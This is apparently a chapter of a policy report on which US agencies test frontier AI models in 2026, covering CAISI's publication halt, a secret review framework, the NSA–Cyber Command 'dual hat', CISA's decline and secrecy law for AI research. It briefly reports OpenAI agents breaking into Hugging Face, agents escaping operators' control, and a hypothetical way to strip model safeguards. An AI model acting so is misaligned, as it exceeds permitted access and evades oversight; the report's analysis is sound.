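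Trump provided no new money, so the agencies had to rely on existing funds. The Treasury had not specifically asked Congress to fund the clearing house in the 2027 budget. The Congressional Research Service also warned of gaps if large developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow or if the review was too short to find the risks. There was already one gap, because the benchmark measures only hacking. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

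### The halt to CAISI's publications

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the details, all from unnamed sources. The officials who gave the instruction included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office had proposed the rival centre. CAISI could still test models and work with other agencies, but some officials complained that the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, but she neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

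On 26 June Senator Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, sent a letter of objection to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, copying Bessent, Lutnick and the Director of the NSA (Budd 2026). He argued that open results help every later researcher, and that the leading companies had come to trust NIST's experts. His best example was CAISI's published work on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. CAISI had found serious security weaknesses in them, and American businesses could use the findings to avoid unsafe products.

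Budd praised the NSA's expertise and asked only that the two bodies work together and that CAISI publish "to the extent possible", not that Trump change the order. His request left the decision with the officials who had imposed the halt.

The agencies could still cooperate. In October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that slip out of their operators' control during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The advice is useful, but it does not include results for any particular model. CAISI's independence looked weaker by November, when PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

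### The unpublished framework

The three lead agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official said that it was complete and had met the deadline. The order makes the benchmark classified but not the framework, so many observers expected to read the framework, but the White House did not release it. The official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that just because things were unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day White House staff briefed a group of companies. According to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, they told the companies that the text would stay private and mentioned a public event to promote it.

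Accounts differ on how much the companies had seen beforehand. Axios reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, while Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that they had still not seen details on the morning of the meeting. Both accounts could be true if the companies had read an early draft but not the final version.

What outsiders know of the contents comes from people at the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gave the fullest list on 4 August:

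- A covered model is a closed one, meaning that its developer keeps the weights private, with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks. The framework defines neither condition clearly.
- Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are outside it.
- During the 30-day review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them.
- Officials from across the administration carry out the review, and no single office is in charge.

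A later *Scoop* from Axios (2026) added that the White House had not let anyone at the briefing scan or photograph the document, so companies were working largely from memory. One source described the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The framework also had no procedure for companies to report incidents publicly, a conspicuous gap after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July.

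The framework excludes open models, which leaves out the leading Chinese ones. A lobbyist told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the framework was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two Chinese open models. A voluntary scheme depends on companies wanting the US government's goodwill, and Chinese developers have little reason to seek it. CAISI's public reports had covered such models, but while the June halt lasted, Chinese open models were outside the new framework and had no public federal test.

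People who disagree on almost everything else in AI policy objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council aide who favours a tougher line on China, called it "baffling" in Fortune (2026). Adam Thierer, who opposes any government control of AI, told Semafor that the administration was creating a de facto licensing regime in secret. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition of left and right that wanted the text published, and points out that large companies had read the rules while most open-source developers had not.

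The companies at the meeting accepted the arrangement, according to Fortune. In early September, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review and found the process "productive". The public knows this only because he mentioned it. Neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results, or even disclose that a review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

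The administration continued to resist disclosure in the courts. Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But ONCD then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### The arguments for each tester

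One argument for having the intelligence agencies test the models is that NSA staff are skilled with software flaws and can see classified evidence about what foreign hackers are doing. A benchmark based on that evidence would be more realistic than one built from public examples, and publishing it would show adversaries what the NSA had learned. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said in Defense One that it would be "insane" for the NSA not to have early access to the most capable hacking tools. But he also wanted a role for Commerce, and the NSA could have early access without running the testing.

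Commerce officials thought that companies would stop cooperating with testing, which was voluntary, if it moved to the spy agencies. The fear was plausible, because the Defense Department, the NSA's parent, had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026 after the company refused some of its demands. Later events have only partly tested the prediction. The largest developers did join a framework in which the NSA has a leading role, but the ODNI centre that Commerce had warned about was never created, and companies eager for the government's favour may accept much that they dislike. Semafor's sources raised a different concern, that companies outside the briefing might stay away because they did not know what they would be agreeing to.

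The officials also worried that foreign governments might regard tests by an intelligence agency as part of America's weapons programme. There is little evidence on this so far. Axios asked whether foreign governments could be trusted partners, but the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Still, a British or German regulator can check a published CAISI report but would have to take a secret NSA assessment on trust.

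Uren's objection to an intelligence monopoly is the strongest, in part because he accepts most of the case for the NSA. He thinks the intelligence agencies should obviously take part, but no agency has all the expertise testing needs, and the NSA does not specialise in biological or chemical weapons. The NSA could keep a secret hacking benchmark while CAISI publishes whatever is safe to publish. The Federation of American Scientists suggests a similar arrangement, in which independent research centres that already work for the Defense Department would check the assessments and NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. This would take longer and cost more, but it would give the NSA's judgements the outside check they now lack.

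### Which moves the theories explain

Theories of bureaucratic politics explain Commerce's resistance well. On Wilson's account, a prudent executive would also have fought the proposal, because CAISI was already testing models when ONCD proposed a rival. But this explanation came after the event, and the theorists had made no prediction that could have proved wrong.

The motive for halting CAISI's reports is harder to judge. The halt suited Cairncross, because a testing office that publishes nothing has trouble convincing Congress that it should keep its role. But he may sincerely have believed that the reports would help attackers, and findings about an unreleased American model might well do so. That argument is weaker for DeepSeek's models, which attackers can download and test themselves. If the halt covered both kinds of report, as press accounts imply, rivalry over control or general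 caution explains it better than a specific security risk.

ONCD's proposal fits Halperin's theory poorly, since Cairncross asked for a large new centre in another agency. Dunleavy's theory fits better, because a small office near the president can shape a policy while leaving others to run it. Niskanen's theory that officials maximise their budgets explains very little here, because the agencies fought over the order even though it came with no new money.

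Wilson's theory does not easily explain the Treasury's leading role. Protecting banks gave Bessent a departmental reason to care about the danger, but it did not require him to co-lead a classified benchmark. His seniority and early alarm probably matter more, in which case a different Treasury secretary might have left the job to others.

The agency interests described in the theories do not explain the cancelled signing. Officials had negotiated the order for months through the usual channels, and if Mint's sources are right, a man with no agency behind him undid that work in one call. This supports Krasner's objection to the theories. Trump's dislike of regulation must have helped, and outsiders cannot tell how much persuading he needed. The Next Web reports that Silicon Valley's allies in the administration lobbied against the draft, but the industry was not united, and OpenAI called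 for a stronger CAISI the week Trump signed the final order.

The same episode also shows how much determined officials can recover. Within twelve days, Trump signed a version that kept the early access, the classified benchmark and the leading agencies' roles. The main publicly confirmed loss was 60 days of the review period, the part companies cared about most.

Some people in the intelligence agencies reportedly wanted testing to be compulsory, contrary to the expectation that agencies avoid binding regulation. But an intelligence agency could have guaranteed access to every new model without being responsible for approving it. The agency would gain a great deal from that access, and would bear little of the blame if someone else had to decide whether to block a release. The reported framework would spread the blame further, since officials from several agencies would share each review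 and no single office would have to answer for a dangerous model that was released.

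## How the US cyber mission was divided

The fight over AI testing is much like an earlier contest over the US cyber mission. In the 2000s, officials had to decide which agencies would attack foreign computer networks and which would protect American ones. The field was new, several agencies claimed it, and the NSA had most of the skill. The NSA and CISA have their places in the 2026 testing system because of how officials divided that mission.

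### The Air Force's failed bid

The Air Force moved first, adding cyberspace to its mission statement alongside air and space in December 2005. In September 2007 it opened a provisional Cyber Command at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, which it planned to make permanent in October 2008. The service advertised its new mission on television while politicians from several states lobbied to host the command's headquarters.

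Mistakes in handling nuclear weapons ended the Air Force's plan for a cyber command. In August 2007 a bomber crew unknowingly flew six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Barksdale, and the Air Force later found that it had also shipped missile fuses to Taiwan by mistake. Defense Secretary Robert Gates dismissed the service's civilian head and its top general in June 2008. Their successors froze the cyber command in August and in October reduced it to a smaller unit under the Air Force's space command. They gave the nuclear bombers and missiles a new command of their own, which now has its headquarters at Barksdale.

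This retreat fits Halperin's idea of organizational essence, since leaders in trouble went back to the mission that had long defined their service. The bid would probably have struggled anyway, because the Army and the Navy had their own network units and many of the government's best hackers worked at the NSA.

### One commander for two organisations

In the month that the Air Force scaled back its plan, NSA analysts discovered malicious code on military networks. According to *Defense Cybersecurity* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the breach began when someone plugged an infected flash drive into a Defense Department laptop in the Middle East. The code spread through classified and unclassified systems and opened a route for data to reach servers under foreign control.

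Gates ordered the creation of US Cyber Command in June 2009 and recommended that the NSA director also lead it. President Obama agreed, and General Keith Alexander, the NSA director, took on the second post in 2010. Officials call this arrangement the "dual hat". Defense officials told GAO that they had wanted the new command to start work sooner by using the NSA's tools and infrastructure, and had wanted one person in charge of the department's cyber work.

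The NSA and Cyber Command do different jobs with similar skills. NSA staff get into foreign networks to collect intelligence and try to stay there unnoticed. Cyber Command defends the military's networks and may also disrupt an enemy's, which the enemy is likely to notice. Defense Secretary Robert Gates could have given the command its own tools and experts, but that would have taken years. The NSA's director had also run a smaller military unit for network attack since 2005, so having one person lead both organisations extended an existing arrangement.

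### A resignation at Homeland Security

Civilian networks were harder to assign, because many people did not want a spy agency inside them. In 2008 the Bush administration set up a National Cybersecurity Center in the Homeland Security Department to coordinate the government's cyber-defence offices. Its first director, the Silicon Valley entrepreneur Rod Beckström, resigned a year later.

Dark Reading's *NCSC director Rod Beckstrom also complains of funding issues* reports that Beckstrom's letter to the homeland security secretary complained that the centre had received only five weeks of funding. He blamed officials in his own department and in the White House budget office. He also wrote that the NSA was pushing to take over much of the centre's work. According to iTnews' *US Cybersecurity chief steps down*, he said the agency wanted to move the centre to its base at Fort Meade, Maryland.

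Beckström thought intelligence officers were the wrong people to lead network defence because their culture was so different from that of people who run and secure networks. He also objected to any single organisation handling all the government's network security and monitoring. In that case, he wrote, "the threats to our democratic processes are significant" (quoted in *Cybersecurity Czar Steps Down, Warns of Growing NSA Influence*, a 2009 notice from the privacy group EPIC). Dennis Blair, the new Director of National Intelligence, had just told Congress that the NSA should be responsible for network security, arguing that it had the talent.

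Beckström's account of the NSA's motives needs some caution because he was losing the fight he described. The agency's staff may simply have thought they could do the work better, and they were probably right about the technical side. His objection to concentrated power did not depend on their motives, though, and it gained force in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about the scale of the NSA's surveillance.

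### How the law caught up

Officials kept civilian networks under Homeland Security, and Congress gradually wrote the division into law. Responsibilities now fall roughly as follows:

| Networks or activity | Who is responsible | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Military and classified networks | Defense Department, with the NSA's director setting security rules for classified systems | No authority over ordinary civilian agencies |
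| Other federal civilian networks | Each agency for its own, under CISA's binding directives | CISA cannot direct the military or the intelligence agencies |
| Privately owned networks | Their owners, with advice from CISA | Cooperation is mostly voluntary |
| Military operations in foreign networks | Cyber Command | Depends heavily on the NSA's tools |
| Criminal hacking | FBI | Investigates crimes but does not run anyone's defences |

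At first Homeland Security had the responsibility but not enough skilled staff. In 2010 it agreed with the Defense Department to exchange personnel, and NSA specialists went to work alongside its cyber-defence staff. In 2014 Congress gave it the power to issue binding directives to civilian agencies. In 2018 Congress turned the office that did this work, the National Protection and Programs Directorate, into CISA. The law mainly raised the office's standing, and it replaced a name that meant little to outsiders.

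Russian intelligence exploited a gap in this division in 2020. Its hackers hid malicious code in software updates from SolarWinds, a Texas company, and used it to enter the networks of at least nine federal agencies. They worked through servers inside the United States, where the law restricts what the NSA may monitor. CISA's detection system, which detected mainly known threats, missed them. FireEye, a private security firm that the same hackers had broken into, discovered the intrusion.

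Congress created ONCD weeks later, in a defence act that it passed over Trump's veto on 1 January 2021. The breach made the office look urgent, but a commission on cyber policy had already proposed it in March 2020, two years after John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser, abolished the White House post of cyber coordinator. Beckström's centre had also been a coordinating body, so ONCD was at least the government's third attempt at coordination. Its first director, Chris Inglis, again came from the NSA, where he had been deputy director.

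Trump replaced the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, in November 2026. MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, will run the office until the Senate votes on the nominee, Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer.

### What the dual hat gained and cost

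GAO's 2017 report is the fullest public review of the dual hat. Its auditors sent questionnaires to 25 parts of the Defense Department and received 14 complete replies on the subject, along with a response for the whole department. They also interviewed NSA and Cyber Command officials. Lawfare's *Separating NSA and CYBERCOM?* cautions that the auditors presented only the department's view and did not recommend keeping or ending the arrangement. The advantages and disadvantages below are officials' opinions, and nobody measured them.

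The clearest gain was speed, because one person could settle disagreements between the two staffs. Separate leaders might have had to take them to the defense secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Sharing buildings, networks and training also saved money. Senior staff on each side could see how the other worked, which helped them develop and test tools together.

Officials also told GAO about several costs:

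- Other military commands worried that the NSA would help Cyber Command before it helped them.
- Cyber Command used the NSA's tools so much that outsiders were more likely to discover them.
- The combined job might become too big for one person as operations grew.
- The two staffs sometimes wanted incompatible things from the same operation.
- Staff found it hard to follow which organisation was paying for what.

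A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had been publishing stolen NSA hacking tools, and attackers used one of the flaws it revealed to spread the WannaCry ransomware around the world in May 2017. Nextgov's *GAO* (2017) mentioned the leak alongside the auditors' warning about tools. But there is no public evidence that Cyber Command's use of the tools caused the leak, and thieves would have wanted them under any arrangement.

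The conflict between the two staffs is more closely connected to the dual hat itself. An analyst who has spent a year getting into an enemy's network loses that access if the military shuts the network down. Under the dual hat, such disputes end quickly because neither staff has its own chief to argue its case higher up. That saves time during an operation, but civilian leaders may never hear of the disagreement.

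Another drawback of having one person lead both the NSA and Cyber Command appeared after GAO's review. In April 2025 Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh, who held both posts, so the two organizations lost their leader on the same day. An acting head ran both for most of the following year.

### Why the arrangement has lasted

The dual hat was supposed to be temporary, according to MeriTalk's *Rudd Vows Review of NSA-CYBERCOM Tie*. In December 2013 a panel that Obama had appointed after the Snowden leaks recommended separating the posts, and he refused. Three years later he supported separation, but by then Congress had set conditions. Before a split, the defense secretary and the country's top military officer must jointly certify that it would not endanger Cyber Command's effectiveness, and the command must have, among other things, its own tools and its own systems for directing operations.

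Those conditions are sensible, but they help keep the arrangement in place. Cyber Command relies on the NSA's tools because the two share a leader, and it cannot have a separate leader until it stops relying on those tools. As long as the sharing works fairly well, few officials have a reason to pay for a second set. In 2023 General Paul Nakasone, who then held both posts, told Congress that a government review had found substantial benefits in having one person hold them.

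General Joshua Rudd now leads both the NSA and Cyber Command. At his confirmation hearing in January 2026 he called the dual hat "a very effective construct" and promised to keep reviewing it. His restructuring of the NSA could change the relationship between the two, but outsiders don't seem to know how. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that in September Rudd gave staff 30 days to replace the agency's directorates with centres for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. The sources could not say what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which contains the agency's AI Security Center, according to Horizon.

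Congress is also arguing over who should supply Cyber Command's people. The Army, Navy, Air Force and other services recruit and train them, with uneven results. The Hans India's *Pentagon sells 'Cyber Command 2.0' overhaul* reports that, at a January hearing, General William Hartman, a senior Cyber Command leader, listed duplicated training and uncompetitive, inconsistent pay among the problems. The Pentagon's remedy, Cyber Command 2.0, gives specialists their own career tracks but leaves them in their existing services.

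Supporters of a separate cyber force want to take recruitment and training away from the existing services. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed one under the Army in June 2026, but her amendment narrowly failed in committee (Novelly, 2026, *Push for new Cyber Force service branch narrowly fails in the Senate*). A think-tank plan published that month estimated that creating the force would cost $10 billion and take a year or more (Stassis, 2026, *Creating a separate Cyber Force would require $10 billion*).

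The Pentagon's top cyber policy official, Katherine Sutton, denies that Cyber Command 2.0 is a way to avoid creating the force. In MeriTalk's *Sutton*, she describes it as groundwork for whichever structure Congress chooses. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, were still studying the options that month at Congress's request. Senators had added a new post of under secretary for cyber, information and networks to their draft defence bill. By late July the House had passed its own version, but the Senate had not begun debating either version, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Seventeen years after Gates's order, Congress and the Pentagon still have not settled who should train the military's hackers or whether their commander should also run a spy agency.

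### CISA's condition in 2026

CISA has the civilian half of the mission. By November 2026 it had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than when Trump took office in January 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, was trying to rebuild the workforce. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* that about 250 prospective hires were awaiting clearance in September.

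The administration's 2027 budget proposal would cut CISA's funding by $385 million and remove about 867 positions, some of which may already be empty. Officials argue that the cuts would return the agency to its core work of defending federal networks and critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. But the proposed cuts include critical infrastructure protection.

No Senate-confirmed director has led CISA since Jen Easterly left in January 2025. Trump's first nominee, Sean Plankey, waited more than a year for confirmation before the White House withdrew his nomination in April 2026. Senator Rick Scott had reportedly blocked him because Homeland Security cancelled a Coast Guard contract with a Florida shipyard, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Nominates Palantir’s LoSapio to Lead CISA*.

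In November Trump chose Michael LoSapio to lead CISA. LoSapio is the security chief of the data-analysis company Palantir and appears never to have worked in government. He would not tell senators whether he would ask for a larger budget. Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, planned to hold up his confirmation after his remarks about the 2021 attack on the Capitol (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*).

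The NSA also spent a long period under an acting head, but it had a much deeper staff to carry it through. CISA depends more on goodwill, because it cannot order most companies to do anything. TechCentral.ie's *Palantir CISO chosen to lead US cyber security effort* reports that many of the agency's longtime partners in critical infrastructure no longer trust it to provide guidance or help, and that the White House seems to be sidelining it in a major AI security initiative. CISA's title as co-leader of the classified AI benchmark will mean little if it cannot spare the people to do the work, just as Beckström's title meant little when his centre had five weeks of money.

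### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The contest over the cyber mission suggests that an urgent new mission goes to whichever agency can start soonest, and that Congress sets the legal boundaries years later. The early steps in AI testing look similar. Trump gave the NSA the decisive role in June 2026 and added a coordinating task force in October, while Congress had not yet assigned the mission by law. If the pattern holds, arrangements that officials describe as provisional could last a decade or more, especially if other agencies come to depend on the NSA's classified systems.

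The parallel is much weaker for building or directing AI. When Gates looked for hackers in 2009, the best ones for his purpose already worked for the government, and he could order them to help. Companies could not compete for the offensive work, since American law generally makes it a crime to break into other people's computers without permission. But in frontier AI, private firms have the leading researchers and models. Hartman told senators in January that Cyber Command was "aggressively leveraging" commercial AI and building classified systems only where it needed to.

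If the AI mission went to whoever had the talent and the tools, it would go to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The cyber precedent therefore does not show which agency would lead a directed programme or a state laboratory. The strongest claimant might be the department with the most leverage over the companies, whether through Pentagon contracts, Commerce's export controls or the Energy Department's facilities. This is an inference, and agencies hardly needed such leverage in the contest over the cyber mission.

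CISA's dealings with banks, utilities and software makers are a closer model for AI than the dual hat, because the companies own the systems and know them best, and the agency mostly has to persuade them. Its recent troubles suggest that a voluntary programme can decay without anyone repealing it, as experienced staff leave and companies stop calling. CAISI, with its voluntary testing agreements, faces the same risk.

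Cyber Command cannot easily leave the NSA, but both answer to the defense secretary, who can make them cooperate. An agency that relied on one company's model would have no shared superior to appeal to, and the company could refuse its terms, as Anthropic did with the Defense Department. A state laboratory would remove that problem by bringing the talent inside the government. But it would bring back the problem of 2009, because whichever agency housed the laboratory would have the people and tools that all the others needed.

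## How the lead agency decides what becomes secret

The agency that ran a national AI effort would decide much of what outsiders could learn about it, and the contenders have different powers to keep secrets. The Energy Department administers its own secrecy law, while the National Science Foundation cannot classify anything. The same discovery could therefore be kept secret or published, depending on which agency funded it.

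### The routes to secrecy

| Route | Who controls it | Does it reach private research? |
|---|---|---|
| National security classification | The president, and officials to whom he delegates authority | Only if the government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it for the government |
| Restricted Data (nuclear weapons information) | Energy Department | Yes, according to the government and one court |
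| Special access programmes | Secretaries of State, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security; Attorney General; Director of National Intelligence | On the same terms as ordinary classification |
| Sensitive compartmented information | Director of National Intelligence | On the same terms as ordinary classification |
| Controlled unclassified information | Each agency, under National Archives rules | Mainly through contracts |
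| Invention secrecy orders | Commissioner for Patents, when a defence agency asks | Yes, once an inventor applies for a patent |

Most secrets come from the first route, whose rules presidents set by executive order. Trump appears not to have replaced Barack Obama's Executive Order 13526 of 2009. As issued, that order requires an official with "original classification authority" to decide whether to classify information. The information must fall into a listed category, such as weapons, intelligence methods or science related to national security. The official must also expect its disclosure to damage national security and be able to describe the damage. The labels Confidential, Secret and Top Secret mark increasing degrees of expected damage.

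The president can also undo these decisions, or let others do so. In July 2026 Trump said that Bill Pulte, then the acting Director of National Intelligence, could declassify whatever he wanted. A former official warned that a careless director could expose the flaws American hackers exploit (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants*).

Special access programmes limit the most sensitive projects to people on an approved list, and a high clearance alone is not enough to get access. The commerce secretary cannot create such a programme without the president's permission. Similar restrictions apply to sensitive compartmented information, which concerns intelligence sources and methods and which staff may read only in specially protected rooms.

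Restricted Data has a firmer legal basis, because Congress defined it in the Atomic Energy Act. It covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, and the making of their fuel. Lawyers call it "born secret" because no official has to classify it, so a new warhead design that a physicist worked out at home would be secret as soon as it was written down. Trump's promise to Pulte probably could not extend to this category, because Congress gave the Energy Department the job of releasing it. However, legislation described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Congress Will Allow Energy Dept to Reclassify Nuke Info* requires the department to get the intelligence director's consent before bringing information about foreign nuclear programmes into the category.

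Controlled unclassified information is sensitive material that does not qualify as secret. Obama created the category in another order, the White House's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010), to replace the inconsistent markings that agencies had invented for themselves. Staff must handle a document according to its label, but an agency cannot refuse a Freedom of Information Act request because of the label.

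In June 2026 the Defense Department asked Congress to let the defense secretary withhold unclassified records that contained national security information if he certified that the harm of disclosure outweighed the public interest. The exemption would also override state public-records laws, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Pentagon seeks extraordinary new power to evade transparency*. In CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws*, a former contractor recalls the usual guidance on controlled unclassified information (CUI): "when in doubt, mark it as CUI." With the new power, a Defense-led programme could withhold AI research even if no official was willing to classify it.

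The patent office belongs to the Commerce Department, but Commerce has little say over which inventions are kept secret. If the Defense Department, the Energy Department or another designated agency says that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the commissioner must keep it secret. AI companies mostly guard their best methods as trade secrets rather than patenting them, so secrecy orders would miss much frontier research.

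### One finding, five agencies

Suppose a researcher discovers that an hour of extra training on harmless-looking text strips the safeguards from most open models. The method fits on one page, and anyone who can rent a computer could use it. Attackers would benefit at once, but the people who build safeguards would also need to see it. The following account of what would happen next is inferred from the rules and from how each agency usually works.

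If a Defense Department contractor made the discovery, programme staff would first consult a security classification guide, which lists facts that officials have already declared secret. If the guide covered the method, they would mark the report to match, which is called derivative classification. If the guide did not cover it, they would secure the report and send it to an official with original classification authority. Even if that official decided against secrecy, staff could mark the report as controlled information and require the contractor to get permission before publishing. A university team doing basic research on a Defense Department grant could usually publish the same finding freely.

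NSA staff would see a method for defeating an AI model's safeguards as both a weakness to fix in American models and a way to tamper with foreign ones. Because the method might serve intelligence work, they would probably put it in a compartment and brief selected companies in private. For ordinary software flaws, the government has a process in which several agencies weigh telling the manufacturer against keeping the flaw for their own use. It is unclear whether a method like this would go through that process.

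An Energy Department laboratory would first have to establish whether the work involved nuclear weapons. If it didn't, the ordinary classification order would apply, much as it does at the Defense Department. But testers often check whether a model with its safeguards removed will answer questions about nuclear bombs. If it gave a correct and sensitive answer, the transcript would be Restricted Data as soon as it appeared, and staff would have to protect it. They might still be able to publish the method without the transcript.

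NIST scientists would lean towards warning the developers and then publishing, because a measurement agency earns its authority by publishing. The commerce secretary can classify information, but only up to Secret. If the scientists had used the classified cyber benchmark or material from the NSA, they would have to apply the NSA's markings to their own results. The NSA could therefore control a Commerce report without running the Commerce Department. Separately, the White House has halted CAISI's publications.

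National Science Foundation officials would have the least power to keep results secret. The foundation has no authority to classify, so staff who thought a result was dangerous would have to send it to an agency that does, which would have 30 days to decide. The result would probably be public by then. The foundation's university grantees own their results, and since 1985 federal policy has been to leave basic research unrestricted unless it is classified. Some funders push researchers to publish, as genomics agencies did by requiring them to release data quickly.

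### Private research and the *Progressive* case

Research that a company pays for and keeps in its own buildings is outside the ordinary classification system. The NSA could classify its own assessment of an Anthropic model, but it could not declare Anthropic's training method secret just because it was powerful. To classify the method, the government would first have to gain control of it through a contract, by buying the technology or by bringing the work into a government laboratory. Otherwise it would need a law like the Atomic Energy Act.

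Only one court case, in 1979, has directly tested that law against the right to publish. Howard Morland, a writer for the small political magazine *The Progressive*, had read public material and interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees to work out how a hydrogen bomb functions, without access to classified documents. The government sued to stop the magazine from printing his article, "The H-Bomb Secret". Its lawyers conceded that many of the individual facts were public, but argued that nobody had put them together in print before.

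Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction against publication. He reasoned that wrongly ruling for the magazine might help cause a thermonuclear war, after which nobody would have a right to publish anything. The magazine appealed. Before the higher court ruled, a newspaper called the *Press Connection* printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* then ran the article.

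So the decision binds no other court, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether private citizens can create a born secret. The best guide to how it might rule is the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the justices refused the government's request to stop newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Lawyers take from that case the test of whether publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Warren thought the bomb article met that test.

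*AI “Born Secret”?*, by Zhang and Henderson, suggests that the Atomic Energy Act may already cover some AI systems. A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter the answers, so perhaps only a particular answer would be secret. Nobody can reliably filter an open model once people have downloaded it, so if its weights contained retrievable bomb designs, the weights themselves might be Restricted Data, and releasing them might be a crime. The Act punishes people who disclose such data with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States. Judge Warren more or less inferred that belief from the danger of the information, and a company that had publicly warned about nuclear risks from its models would find it hard to plead ignorance.

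This is a plausible extension of one untested ruling, and it applies only to nuclear weapons. A recipe for a pathogen or a method of removing safeguards is not Restricted Data, however dangerous it is.

### Proposals to classify AI research

Some researchers want to extend the nuclear approach to AI. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine a scheme that would let agencies classify sensitive AI research even when private researchers had done it. They compare computer chips to nuclear fuel and better algorithms to nuclear physics. They think the scheme would require a new law because courts now expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of this importance. They consider the Defense Production Act a poor substitute because Congress wrote it to secure supplies, not to restrict research.

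Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, have introduced a narrower bill, the ATOMIC Act. It would have the Energy Department's laboratories test the largest models for nuclear risks (Deseret News, 2026). Its definition of an "AI nuclear incident" includes a model generating Restricted Data. The bill would not classify AI research in general, but it would give the Energy Department a regular reason to inspect frontier models and a secrecy law to apply to what it found.

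The case for secrecy starts with preventing theft, which was also one of Aschenbrenner's reasons for wanting a government project. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2025) makes a related argument for treating frontier models as strategic national assets. Its author has written at length about the harms of government secrecy but thinks disclosure rules cannot deal with malicious users or the possibility that China develops AGI first.

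Secrecy can also prevent misuse. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Mark and Scher cite the episode as evidence that withholding a single result can matter. Szilard withheld his before the government required him to.

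Supporters also hope secrecy would protect the lead that is supposed to allow time for safety. The atomic precedent is discouraging. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. Once that project was under way, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed it the design of the American bomb.

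AI research would be harder to hide than either of those secrets. Building a bomb took huge industrial plants, but many AI experiments need only rented computers. Mark and Scher point to Jack Teixeira, a young airman who shared classified documents in online chat rooms before his arrest in 2023, as a sign of how easily secrets now spread. They also expect a classification scheme to struggle in court, because the government would have to show that a paper threatened immediate and irreparable harm. When they wrote, in September 2025, they knew of no demonstration of AI's destructive power. The government has had better evidence since the alarm over Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face, but neither event proves that publishing a particular paper would be catastrophic.

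Secrecy could also make AI systems less safe. University researchers and independent testers find many of the faults in models, but they cannot fix a weakness they have never heard of, and an attacker might rediscover it. If an agency kept its tests secret, outsiders could not point out the bad ones. The Federation of American Scientists would like research centres such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory to check the NSA's assessments, which could partly make up for the loss of outside scrutiny. Their agreements restrict other business, so they have no financial stake in a developer's success. They could catch technical errors, but they would still depend on their sponsors for money, and the public could not check their work.

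The case for secrecy is much stronger for model weights than for research papers. Stolen weights give a thief a finished system at once, and publishing them teaches defenders little. Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that researchers write and discuss, but not the weights. A sensible lead agency would therefore guard the weights closely and classify only the occasional paper that gave enough detail to build such a system.

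### The uranium at Oak Ridge

The Manhattan Project used compartmentation, so people learned only what their own jobs required. Its Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and employed 22,000 people at its peak, according to the National Park Service. Almost none of them knew what they were making.

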